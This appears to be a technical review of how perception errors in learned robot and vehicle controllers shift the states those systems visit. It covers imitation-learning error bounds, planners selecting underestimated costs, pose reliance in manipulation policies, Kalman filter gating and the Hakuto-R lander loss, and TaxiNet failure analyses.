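Reweighting requires the visit shares $d_\pi$, which depend on perception because the controller acts on perception's output. Changing the perception network therefore changes both $\ell$ and $d_\pi$.

In a simple model, a vehicle outside the region enters it with probability 1/15 at each step, because the route passes close by, and a vehicle inside leaves as soon as perception is correct for one step. If perception is wrong 90% of the time and errors are independent, a vehicle inside leaves with probability 1/10 at each step. It therefore spends (1/15) / (1/15 + 1/10) = 40% of its time in the region, the figure used before.

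One replacement network, A, halves the error rate in the region to 45%. Another, B, lowers it only to 80%. B also has a slight bias elsewhere, too small to count as an error, that steers the vehicle towards the region, so the vehicle enters it at one step in five.

| Network | Error rate in the region | Time in the region | Error rate on the original network's visits | Error rate on its own visits |
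|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 40% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| A | 45% | 10.8% | 18.6% | 5.8% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 32.6% | 40.5% |

A test on images recorded while the original network was steering would understate the benefit of network A. It would also rank network B above the original, although B makes more errors when it is steering. Real systematic errors recur from step to step, so a vehicle would probably stay longer in a region where they occur than this model implies.

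*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes the same circularity for calibration. An engineer runs a robot, records perception errors in the states it visits, and widens the perceived obstacles until they cover the real ones with the desired probability. The planner then takes different paths around the larger obstacles, so the robot views them from positions that the calibration data do not represent, and the coverage guarantee no longer applies. The paper's method avoids this by using the worst error over all states in each environment, which does not depend on the policy.

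Correcting perception for the states a system reaches requires data from those states, but which states it reaches depends on the corrected perception. Spencer and colleagues call this a "chicken-or-egg problem". One approach is to alternate between running the system and correcting its perception until neither the states it reaches nor the correction changes much.

### The same problem in imitation learning

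The mathematics of this dependence comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Spencer and colleagues trace the first observation of the problem to Pomerleau's 1989 work. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how fast a learner's errors can accumulate. The result also applies to a vehicle with learned perception if the "expert" is the same controller with perfect perception and a "mistake" is a perception error that changes the action.

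Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's average rate of mistakes in the states that the expert visits. Let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the learner visits the same states as the expert until its first mistake. The chance of making that mistake at a given step is therefore no larger than the error rate measured for that step on expert data, and these rates add up to $T\epsilon$. After the first mistake, the learner may be in unfamiliar states and err at every remaining step, making at most $T$ mistakes in total. Multiplying the two bounds gives an expected number of mistakes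 of at most $T^2\epsilon$. If an early mistake did not affect later states, the expected number would be only $T\epsilon$.

Quadratic growth occurs in an example by Kääriäinen, cited by Ross and colleagues, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own prediction, so an error carries forward until a second error cancels it. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes. Ross and colleagues' formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the program always received the correct item.

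The learner's extra cost grows linearly with $T$ if the learner has a low error rate in the states it visits itself and the expert can recover from a mistake with little added cost. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the expert's later cost, the learner's extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the learner visits. Ross and colleagues designed the DAgger algorithm to achieve a low error rate in those states. It runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state visited, adds these examples to all earlier ones, and trains again. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies does nearly as well in the states it visits as the best policy in its class does on the collected data.

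Running an unfinished policy on a real vehicle can be dangerous. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) therefore collects new car-steering data only with policies that it has first proved stable.

Spencer and colleagues combine these results with the ratio $C$ of visited to recorded states. If the learner's error rate on expert data is $\epsilon$, its extra cost is at most the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. With $C = 40$ and $u = 1$, the first bound is smaller for any run longer than 40 steps. They also found that plain copying solved the benchmark tasks then common, because the learner's model could represent the expert's policy and there was enough data. Those benchmarks therefore revealed little about how errors build up in harder problems.

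### What later work has refined

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a better training method removes much of the quadratic growth. The method trains a single policy, used at every time step, to assign high probability to the expert's actions. If the expert is deterministic and its policy is in the class the learner chooses from, then for a given number of demonstrations the learner's shortfall in total reward grows at most linearly with $T$, and not at all if the total reward has a fixed limit. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as the runs became longer.

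This result concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs. Foster and colleagues confirm that the quadratic bound remains the best possible in general for someone who knows only a measured error rate. The assumption that the policy class includes the expert's policy is also doubtful when the learner relies on camera images. If an image shows too little of the runway to locate the aircraft, no network can reproduce the actions of a controller that knows the true position.

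When actions are continuous, as steering angles are, the learned action almost never matches the expert's exactly, so counting every difference as a mistake gives $\epsilon = 1$ and a useless bound. A useful bound has to account for the size of the differences, and how they grow depends on the physics. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves.

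The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable, but either expert's corrections would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. A learner that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of the two systems.

The result applies to smooth, memoryless policies whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the state. It also assumes that the learner does not know the physics, so it does not directly cover TaxiNet, which has a hand-written controller designed for known motion. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain copying works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the states. The learner then has examples from the states its errors lead to, which is also why a small $C$ helps.

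Measurements suggest that small action errors often grow, but not at their initial rate for long. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action in twelve simulated robot-arm tasks and tracked the deviation from an undisturbed run. When the robot replayed recorded actions in a lifting task, the deviation at least doubled over the first 8 steps from 70% of the starting states, according to the fitted growth. Over 24 steps, it at least doubled from only 21%, because it rose quickly and then levelled off. It halved from almost none of the starting states. When the learned policy could react at every step, the deviation often stopped growing but rarely shrank. Feedback from a learned policy therefore cannot be relied on to bring the robot back to familiar states.

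### A learned controller that leaves its training range

Lippi analyses how a network that helps to steer a system changes the states it encounters. The analysis tracks the sensitivity $S_k$, which is how far the state at step $k$ moves per unit change in the network's parameters:

$$S_{k+1} = \Phi_k S_k + \Lambda_k$$

The factor $\Phi_k$ carries the existing displacement into the next step, and $\Lambda_k$ adds the displacement from the network's current action. If both are constant and the loop is stable, $S_k$ settles at $(I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda$. Multiplying this by the parameter error gives the displacement formula from the previous section. In a system with one state variable and $\Phi = 0.95$, an error that pushes the state by 1 cm per step eventually displaces it by 20 cm.

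The formula is a local approximation. It requires a small parameter error, values of $\Phi$ and $\Lambda$ that vary little, and a conventional controller that keeps the loop stable for any fixed network parameters. The parameter error must also affect the action, but many parameter changes in a large network do not affect it.

Lippi tested the idea on a simulated oscillator, a simple model of an exoskeleton joint:

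$$x_{k+1} = 1.05\,x_k + 0.15\,x_k^3 + u_k + w_k$$

The joint is unstable without control. A conventional controller first made it follow a slow wave with an amplitude of 0.3 for 150 steps. At that amplitude the cubic term is at most about 0.004, well below the 0.025 standard deviation of the noise $w_k$. The network therefore had almost no information about the cubic term when it learned from these data to compensate for the controller's remaining errors. Lippi then froze the network's parameters and had the joint follow a much larger wave, with the conventional controller still active.

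With the fixed network, the joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.122, compared with 0.204 for the conventional controller alone and 0.0044 for a network that kept learning during the run. The fixed network therefore improved tracking when the joint stayed stable, but an average over those runs leaves out its main failure, which was divergence. Continued learning also needed a suitable speed. The error was 0.71 when the network learned too slowly, and 19.3 when it learned too fast and without a limit on each update.

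The experiment supports only limited conclusions. The formula predicts a bounded shift, so it does not cover the 64 runs that diverged. Lippi attributes the divergence to a small initial shift that takes the joint into a range where the linear approximation fails. The larger wave would also have taken the joint beyond its training range whatever the network did, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the network's influence. Finally, the experiment concerns a learned controller, not a camera. The network received the true state, and its error was in the actions it computed.

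### Planners select favourable errors

So far, the vehicle has reached poor-perception regions as a side effect of steering. A planner that compares several paths can also select them directly. Suppose it perceives the cost of path $i$ as

$$\hat c_i = c_i + e_i$$

where $c_i$ is the true cost and $e_i$ the error, and it picks the path with the lowest $\hat c_i$. A path can have a low perceived cost because it is good or because perception underestimates its cost, so the choice favours underestimated paths.

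If ten paths are equally good and the errors in their estimated costs are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the planner picks the path with the lowest error. On average, it underestimates the cost of this path by about $1.54\sigma$, although the average error over all ten paths is zero. With three paths the figure is $0.85\sigma$, and with a hundred it is $2.51\sigma$. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated.

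The effect is larger for paths whose cost perception estimates poorly. Suppose perception is perfect for nine of ten equally good paths, and the tenth crosses a region where the cost estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The planner takes the tenth path whenever the estimate is too low, which is half the time instead of one time in ten. The average error of a random path would then be a poor guide to the errors on the paths the vehicle drives.

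Differences in true cost weaken the effect. The planner picks the worse of two paths 24% of the time if their true costs differ by $\sigma$, but less than 2% of the time if they differ by $3\sigma$. An error that shifts the cost of all paths equally doesn't change the choice.

If perception's errors are random each time, a planner that repeats its calculation is likely to switch to another path, but if they are systematic and depend only on the state, it picks the same path, whose cost is underestimated, every time it starts from the same place. The vehicle's records will then contain many images from that path and few from paths whose cost is overestimated. Retraining on these records can correct the underestimate, but a good path whose cost is overestimated may stay unused indefinitely.

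The same effect appears in experiments with world models, which are networks that predict what a robot's camera will show after a series of actions. A planner searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. The errors here are in predicted images, but the planner selects among them in the same way. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), a simulated agent had to pass through a door in a wall. As the search continued, the predicted results kept getting closer to the goal image, but the share of successful plans peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The search had replaced working plans with plans that the model wrongly rated higher. Tian and colleagues trace these wrong ratings to position labels in the training data that did not match the images.

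The size of the problem varies between systems. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round, and the other six lost at most 8%. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked for each failure whether the model rated a known solution above the plans already considered. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, it usually did, so the planner had failed to find a good plan. In the Metaworld robot-arm tasks, the model never rated the known solution above the failed plan that the planner chose.

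The cost measure itself was sound in Metaworld. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the images that resulted from carrying out the plans, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.54 on the predicted images. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging similar human or scripted demonstrations without using the model solved 127, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

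A more powerful search does not always exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the predicted and actual returns of plans from several planners. The predictions were too high by similar amounts for all of them, and a planner that combined gradients with random sampling exploited the model no more than sampling alone did. Part of the overestimate came from how the value estimates were trained. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), however, finds that planning takes a model into states that were rare or absent in its training data. Its remedy, which resembles DAgger, is to correct the planner's own trajectories and retrain the model on them.

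### An indoor robot that steers into walls

Besides TaxiNet, Chakraborty and Bansal studied a wheeled robot in a simulated office. The robot knows its own position and speed exactly but has no map of the obstacles. A network uses a camera image, the robot's speed and the goal position to compute an intermediate point, and a planner computes a smooth path to that point. Chakraborty and Bansal calculated which starting states allow the robot to reach its goal without a collision, then examined the camera images from failed runs.

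In one corridor where the robot only had to continue straight ahead, the network placed the intermediate point inside the wall to the robot's right, in the direction of a shorter route to the goal, and the robot crashed. When Chakraborty and Bansal gave this wall the colour of another one, the network placed the point on open floor. The robot also drove into a glass door through which the floor was visible. Elsewhere it headed for two gaps too narrow for its 40 cm width, one between a chair and a table and the other between a stack of chairs and a wall.

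These failures are consistent with selection. When perception mistakes a wall for free space, a robot looking for a short route will tend to take the apparent shortcut, whereas mistaking free space for a wall usually only causes a detour. The evidence for selection is indirect, though, because this network outputs a point without scores for the alternatives. Chakraborty and Bansal interpret the failures as the robot trying to reach the goal faster.

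The robot's position also affected how well it perceived its surroundings. Near obstacles, the camera saw less of their shape while the robot needed more precise directions. The robot hit the corner of a table and the legs of chairs even though its planned path curved around them. When Chakraborty and Bansal started it further from the chairs, the same network had a clearer view, computed a better point and brought the robot to its goal.

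## How past perception errors persist in the robot's own state and memory

In the examples so far, a perception error lasts because the vehicle stays where perception is wrong. An error can also outlast the reading that caused it. A robot that acts on a wrong reading moves to a different place than it otherwise would, and its position-tracking software stores an estimate based on that reading. If a policy or filter then uses the robot's pose or the stored estimate to evaluate new readings, the old error affects the result.

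Suppose a robot arm reaches for a can using a camera whose position readings have a standard deviation of 12 mm. The arm moves to where one reading puts the can, and the policy then averages the arm's position with that same reading, as if they were independent estimates. Averaging two independent estimates of this quality would reduce the standard deviation to 12/√2, or about 8.5 mm. But here both estimates come from the same reading, so their average equals that reading and has the same error.

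### What a demonstrator's pose reveals

Policies learn to use the pose this way because, in their training data, the gripper's position indicates roughly where the object is. The human demonstrator sees the object and steers the gripper towards it. Malili measured how much imitation policies rely on this clue in two simulated tasks, fitting a nut (Square) and moving a can (Can), with 200 human demonstrations of each.

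Malili added random noise with standard deviation $s$ to the object's position in every training observation and left the demonstrator's actions unchanged. The policies were of two kinds: diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise from a random sequence step by step, and plain feed-forward networks. Both learned to estimate the object's position approximately as

$$\hat W = m + \alpha\,(Y - m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2}$$

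Here $Y$ is the noisy reading, and $m$, which Malili calls the anchor, is the position inferred from the robot's own pose. $V$ is the variance of the anchor's error, and $s^2$ is the variance of the reading's noise. The more accurate the anchor is relative to the reading, the less weight the reading gets.

For diffusion policies on Square, the anchor's error $\sqrt V$ is about 6.5 mm. With $s$ = 12 mm, $\alpha = V/(V + s^2)$ = 42.25 / (42.25 + 144), or about 0.23. If the reading shifts by 10 mm at a recorded state, the policy acts as if the object had moved by only 2.3 mm.

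Malili calculated $V$ from the value of $\alpha$ measured at 12 mm of noise, so the formula matches at that level by construction. To test the formula, Malili used the same $V$ to predict $\alpha$ at other noise levels. The ten predictions, all written down before the test policies were trained, had an average error of 0.025. The largest error was for diffusion policies on Square at 6 mm, where the formula gave 0.53 and the measured value was 0.43. A standard statistical method that calculates $V$ from a linear model of the demonstrations had an average error of 0.37. It estimates the anchor's error on Square at about 30 mm, which would make $\alpha$ 0.86 at 12 mm of noise.

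Even without an anchor, a policy could give too little weight to its readings by overestimating their noise and falling back on the object's average position. Such a policy would place objects 37% to 75% of the way towards that average, even with perfect readings. The measured shift was 0.3% to 5%, which rules this explanation out.

### Why the discount fails when the policy drives

A low $\alpha$ appears to protect against perception errors on recorded data, where the pose comes from a demonstrator who saw the object. When the policy drives, the pose comes from the policy's own earlier estimates.

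Until the gripper touches something, a constant offset $\delta$ in the readings produces the same readings as an object displaced by $\delta$. The robot starts from the same pose with the same reading in both cases, so it takes the same actions and moves through the same poses. A policy that can reach a displaced object must therefore follow a false offset just as far, whatever its $\alpha$.

A simplified model shows how the error builds up. Assume that the anchor is correct at the start and that after each decision the pose points exactly to the policy's last estimate. With a constant offset $\delta$, the error of the estimate after $n$ decisions is

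$$\big(1 - (1-\alpha)^n\big)\,\delta$$

For $\alpha$ = 0.23 and an offset of 10 mm, the error is 2.3 mm after one decision, 7.3 mm after five and 9.3 mm after ten. The low $\alpha$ delays the error but does not reduce its final size. By contrast, independent reading errors of 12 mm partly cancel in this model, leaving the estimate with a standard deviation of about 4.3 mm.

Malili tested the closed loop by adding a constant 10 mm offset to the readings and recording the gripper's position when it first began to close. The closed-loop sensitivity is the shift in that position per millimetre of offset, relative to a policy trained without noise. Fifteen policies passed the preset checks for competence and for an $\alpha$ far enough below 1 to make the test informative. In all 15, the closed-loop sensitivity exceeded $\alpha$. Eight followed the offset fully, which required a sensitivity of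 at least 0.8, and seven followed it partly. The result confirms the loss of protection, but not Malili's stricter prediction that all 15 would follow the offset fully.

Of the seven policies that followed the offset only partly, three were feed-forward networks, and this was fairly clearly because they were slow to respond to any displacement, real or false. When Malili moved the real object instead of the reading, they followed it only 60% to 81% of the way. Nobody has run this check on the other four, which were diffusion policies, so they may have kept some real protection against false readings.

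The diffusion policies trained on more noise also failed more often, even when their readings at test time were perfect:

| Training noise (mm) | α on Can | Success on Can | α on Square | Success on Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 82% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 88% | 0.43 | 70% |
| 12 | 0.25 | 65% | 0.23 | 43% |
| 24 | 0.09 | 22% | 0.09 | 43% |

In another test on Can, Malili used $\alpha$ to predict the success rates of policies trained at two new noise levels. The predicted rates were 76% and 40%, and the actual rates were 76% and 38%. The amount of training noise predicted success equally well, so the test does not show that a low $\alpha$ causes the failures. The relation was weak for the feed-forward networks.

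Training with noise did not reliably help against fresh noise either. With 12 mm of fresh noise at test time, diffusion policies trained with noise did no better on average than those trained on clean data, though the feed-forward networks improved on Square. Policies trained without noise already averaged over several past readings, probably because they carry out a batch of actions for each reading.

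These experiments used simulated arms, artificial Gaussian noise, two tasks and two training runs per setting. The policies received the object's position as numbers rather than images. Real perception errors change with viewpoint and occlusion, but the offset in these experiments stayed constant. However, the argument about identical runs requires only an error that looks like a displaced object from every pose the robot passes through.

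### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Probability theory offers a general explanation of how a system mistakes its own actions for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone watching can infer the prize's location from the expert's choice. An imitator that doesn't know the location picks a box at random. If it interprets its own choice as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in that box, although the probability is still one half.

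Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the agent observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The formula on the left is correct for an expert's action. The formula on the right is for the agent's own action and drops the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, so the agent learns from the effects of its action but not from having chosen it. Applying the second formula requires knowing what causes what, and training a policy only to match recorded actions doesn't build in that knowledge. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem shrinks when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. For the arm with a constant offset, that happens only at contact.

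Related failures occur in imitation learning. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that giving a learner more information can make it perform worse, because it may rely on a signal that merely accompanies the expert's action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the case where that signal is the previous action.

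Experiments with real robots show that camera-based policies also rely heavily on the robot's pose. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) closed a robot's gripper too early, near a cup but not around it. The joint readings then suggested a successful grasp, while the images showed none. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to where it was supposed to put the cup. When the researchers set the joint readings to zero, it carried on in only 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33. However, without the joint readings, its success rate in normal use fell from 70% to 40%.

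Removing the pose input hurt performance less when the policy was trained without it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot to pick up a pen from a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 cm. When they shifted the reported height of the arm to match the table, it succeeded every time, so the camera images were sufficient and the pose input had caused the failures. A policy trained without that input, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist, succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at 72 cm and 29 of 30 at 90 cm.

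Lu, Xia and colleagues (*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, 2026) attribute the reliance on pose signals to training. These signals are simple and reduce the training error quickly, so the part of the network that processes images learns less. In a simulated assembly task, they had a policy that used only images control the robot, but replaced its actions for ten steps with those of a policy that also used the pose. The replacement did little harm during steady movements but clearly reduced performance when the robot had to locate its target. Their remedy is to weaken, at such moments, the training signal to the part of the network that processes pose.

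A robot's starting pose can determine what it does. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, found a pose from which a humanoid repeatedly favoured its right hand for an apple on its left. Adding training data around another starting pose where the robot did poorly raised the success rate there from 30% to 75%.

### Filters that reject correct measurements

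In many robots, a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining sensor measurements, sits between perception and the controller. It stores an estimate of the state and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. At each step, it predicts the next state from the known motion, then corrects the prediction with new measurements.

To guard against faulty sensors, most filters first check whether a measurement is plausible. For a single quantity, the check computes

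$$d^2 = \frac{\nu^2}{P + R}$$

where $\nu$ is the difference between measurement and prediction, $P$ the variance of the prediction and $R$ the variance of the measurement. *FusionCore* (2026), which describes a filter for mobile robots, sets the limit for a heading measurement at 10.83, or about 3.3 standard deviations. A measurement beyond the limit leaves the estimate unchanged.

If the filter's variances are right, this limit rejects one correct measurement in a thousand. But the check compares each measurement with the filter's own estimate, so correct measurements fail when the estimate is wrong and $P$ is small. For example, if a hypothetical lander's estimated altitude and range sensor each have a standard deviation of 10 m, the filter rejects any measurement more than about 47 m from its prediction. If the estimate is wrong by 3 km, the filter rejects every correct measurement.

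The estimate becomes more uncertain while no measurements are accepted, so the limit on acceptable discrepancies slowly widens. If $P$ grows by 1 m² per second, it takes more than nine days for a 3 km discrepancy to become acceptable.

These errors may be hard to detect from the filter's own statistics. According to *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025), engineers usually compute these statistics only from the measurements the filter accepts. The paper proves that this understates the differences between predicted and actual measurements, even when the filter's model is perfect. If the filter rejects measurements more than two standard deviations from its prediction, the computed variance of these differences is about 23% too low.

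Camera delays can also cause wrong rejections. According to *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs*, an accurate measurement that arrives late may fail the check if the vehicle is moving fast. At 20 m/s, a 0.2 s delay shifts the apparent position by 4 m.

### The Hakuto-R landing failure

A rejected measurement led to the loss of Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace. According to ispace (2023), the lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km on 26 April 2023, Japan time. The altitude calculated from motion sensors at first converged with the laser range finder's readings, according to SpaceNews's report on the company's briefing.

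The lander then crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply, which was correct. But the measurement differed too much from the software's own estimate, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and blocked its altitude data from then on. The estimate later reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. The lander was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as planned for the last moments before touchdown. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

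The figures are mostly consistent. At 1 m/s, the lander would have taken about 83 minutes to descend the remaining 5 km. A free fall from that height in lunar gravity ends at about 127 m/s, which agrees with the impact speed of more than 100 m/s that SpaceNews reports. But the cliff explains only about 3 km of the 5 km error, and ispace did not explain the rest in its release. One possible source is drift in the motion sensors after the software blocked the range finder.

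During the slow descent far above the ground, the lander's range finder was right, but the error persisted in the filter's state. A restarted filter that accepted the range finder's reading would have had the correct altitude at once. The descent resembles a false equilibrium, but restarting the software would have changed nothing in the earlier example of a vehicle 6 m off its line, because perception was wrong at that position.

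ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, told the briefing that the rule that blocked the sensor was meant to make the lander more robust against a hardware failure. That risk was real, as the company's next lander also hit the surface too fast in June 2025, and ispace (2025) attributes this to the range finder itself, which delivered valid measurements too late. The company ruled out the guidance software as a cause.

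In 2023, the rule did not account for what terrain to expect. ispace had originally planned to land on a plain with few craters, but changed the site after completing the main design review in February 2021. It concluded that its simulations had not adequately represented the ground along the new route. Moon Monday, a newsletter on lunar exploration, reports that the company chose the final site only a month before the launch in December 2022.

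### Letting a filter recover

A filter can reduce the influence of a surprising measurement without discarding it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this for a neural network's estimates of a spacecraft's relative motion. When $d^2$ exceeds a limit, the filter multiplies the measurement's assumed variance by the ratio of $d^2$ to that limit, so more surprising measurements get less weight.

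If the invented lander used this rule with a limit of 6.63, which a correct measurement exceeds 1% of the time, the first measurement that was 3 km off would move the estimate by about 0.4 m. A single wild measurement would therefore do almost no harm. Each correction would be larger as the gap closed, and if $P$ stayed constant, about 3,400 consistent measurements would remove the error. At ten measurements per second, that would take just under six minutes. A sensor with a lasting fault would pull a correct estimate away in the same time, so the method works only if persistent disagreement comes more often from a wrong estimate than from a wrong sensor.

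NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends a command that can override the plausibility check, and another that resets the filter's variance without changing its estimate. In the lander example, raising the estimate's standard deviation to 1 km would make the 3 km discrepancy only three standard deviations, so the filter would accept the next measurement and move its estimate almost all the way to it. Both commands require someone, or some other part of the system, to notice that the filter is rejecting good data.

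*Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a handbook edited by Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), gives the same advice and also recommends keeping a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered since the filter started. A bad measurement cannot corrupt this backup, so it can be used to restart the filter without the stored error, although it becomes less accurate the longer it runs.

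## Poses, markings and light that mislead a taxiing aircraft

Two studies of TaxiNet, both using the flight simulator X-Plane, traced how perception errors arising from camera images affected the aircraft's path. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues had the system steer an aircraft thousands of times and looked for what the failed runs had in common. In 2022, Chakraborty and Bansal calculated which starting states lead the aircraft off the runway. Boeing never intended to deploy the prototype, so the failure rates are those of an early research system.

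### About 4,000 simulated runs

Fremont and colleagues placed the aircraft up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 m down the runway and up to 30° off the runway's direction. They also varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the amount of rain, and cloud cover, which had six settings. For each run, a program drew a random combination of these conditions and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds.

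An aircraft that starts 8 m from the centreline cannot meet Boeing's requirement to stay within 1.5 m of it. The researchers therefore relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the run. The aircraft met this relaxed requirement in 55.2% of just over 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. In the remaining 35.7%, it stayed on the runway but did not meet the requirement.

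When the failed runs were repeated with the true cross-track and heading errors in place of the network's estimates, every run met the requirement. The controller could therefore cope with all these starts, and every failure depended on perception errors. But the test removes all perception errors at once, so it doesn't distinguish an error that starts a deviation from later errors that occur only because the aircraft has already deviated.

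### The aircraft's own shadow

Fremont and colleagues scored each run by how far it stayed within the limit or exceeded it, and plotted the scores against each condition. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently badly in the dim light of early morning. The effect of clouds was harder to explain, because dark clouds led to much worse results than a clear sky at 8 am but better results at 2 pm.

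TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time, so too much brightness could not explain its errors. The images suggested that the aircraft's shadow was the cause. The shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make it much fainter.

The researchers tested this by fixing the aircraft's starting position, removing the clouds and varying only the time of day. They ran the series once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon in the first series, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. Since nothing else differed between the two series, this is strong evidence that shadows caused the fluctuations.

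*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, reports the same pattern in separate tests of Boeing's taxiing system. The success rate was high from about 9 am to 1 pm, then dropped sharply when part of the wing's shadow reached the visible runway. The network's training images were taken at 9 am. These tests allowed deviations of up to 40 feet (12 m), so the shadow pushed the aircraft far beyond a strict 1.5 m limit.

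An aircraft's shadow travels with it, so as long as the heading and the sun's position change little, the shadow covers the same part of every image and can produce a similar error all the way down the runway. He et al. saw a similar one-sided effect when they simulated a camera with badly set brightness and contrast. All runs began at the same position and heading, and most of the failed ones veered left into the grass, a stronger bias to one side than errors that averaged out would have produced.

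Some errors occur only at a particular place on the runway. Fremont and colleagues' aircraft veered off completely between about 1,350 and 1,500 m down the runway, typically exceeding the limit by about 30 m. Another runway crosses there and obscures both the centreline and the edge markings.

### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on as many images as Boeing had used for the original, drawn from the same wide range of conditions. They took one image from each sampled combination of conditions instead of recording whole runs.

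One network learned from randomly sampled conditions, and another from conditions chosen with a Halton sequence, which spreads the samples more evenly. For a third network, half the training images came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, which includes the intersection, and another 35% came from the first 400 m.

| Network | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway | Missed the requirement but stayed on |
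|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% | 35.7% |
| Random sampling | 82% | 3.9% | 14% |
| Even sampling | 83% | 0.6% | 16% |
| Extra images of problem areas | 86% | 0.5% | 14% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. Training on evenly sampled data cut the share of runs that left the runway to a fifteenth of the original, but only halved the share that stayed on the runway and still missed the requirement. Random and even sampling differed mainly in how many aircraft left the runway. Even sampling may have done better because it left fewer gaps in the training data, although chance differences between the two training runs could also have contributed.

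The intersection remained a problem. In a search for failures of the randomly sampled network, about 79% of the starting points were between 1,400 and 1,600 m. The third network rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. It also did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. The number of images was fixed, so extra images of the intersection meant fewer of other places.

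Adding images of failures to the training data did not improve the network. Fremont and colleagues took a network trained on randomly sampled images, which met the requirement in 82% of runs, and continued its training with 20% more images. General images raised the figure to 85%. Images from the states where the search had found failures left it at 82%, and images of the intersection alone reduced it to 73%.

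### Computing every unsafe start

Random runs leave gaps between the starting states they try. Chakraborty and Bansal instead computed a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within a given time. They counted any position 10 m or more from the centreline as off the runway. Since the state alone determines the steering under fixed light, they could tabulate the steering in advance. The method has five steps:

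1. Divide the states into a grid, with 101 values each for the cross-track error (up to 11 m either side), the distance down the runway (100 to 250 m) and the heading error (up to 28° either side). This gives about 1.03 million states, spaced 0.22 m, 1.5 m and 0.56° apart.
2. For each state, render the camera image in X-Plane, run the network on it and calculate the steering. The result is a table of how the aircraft turns in every state.
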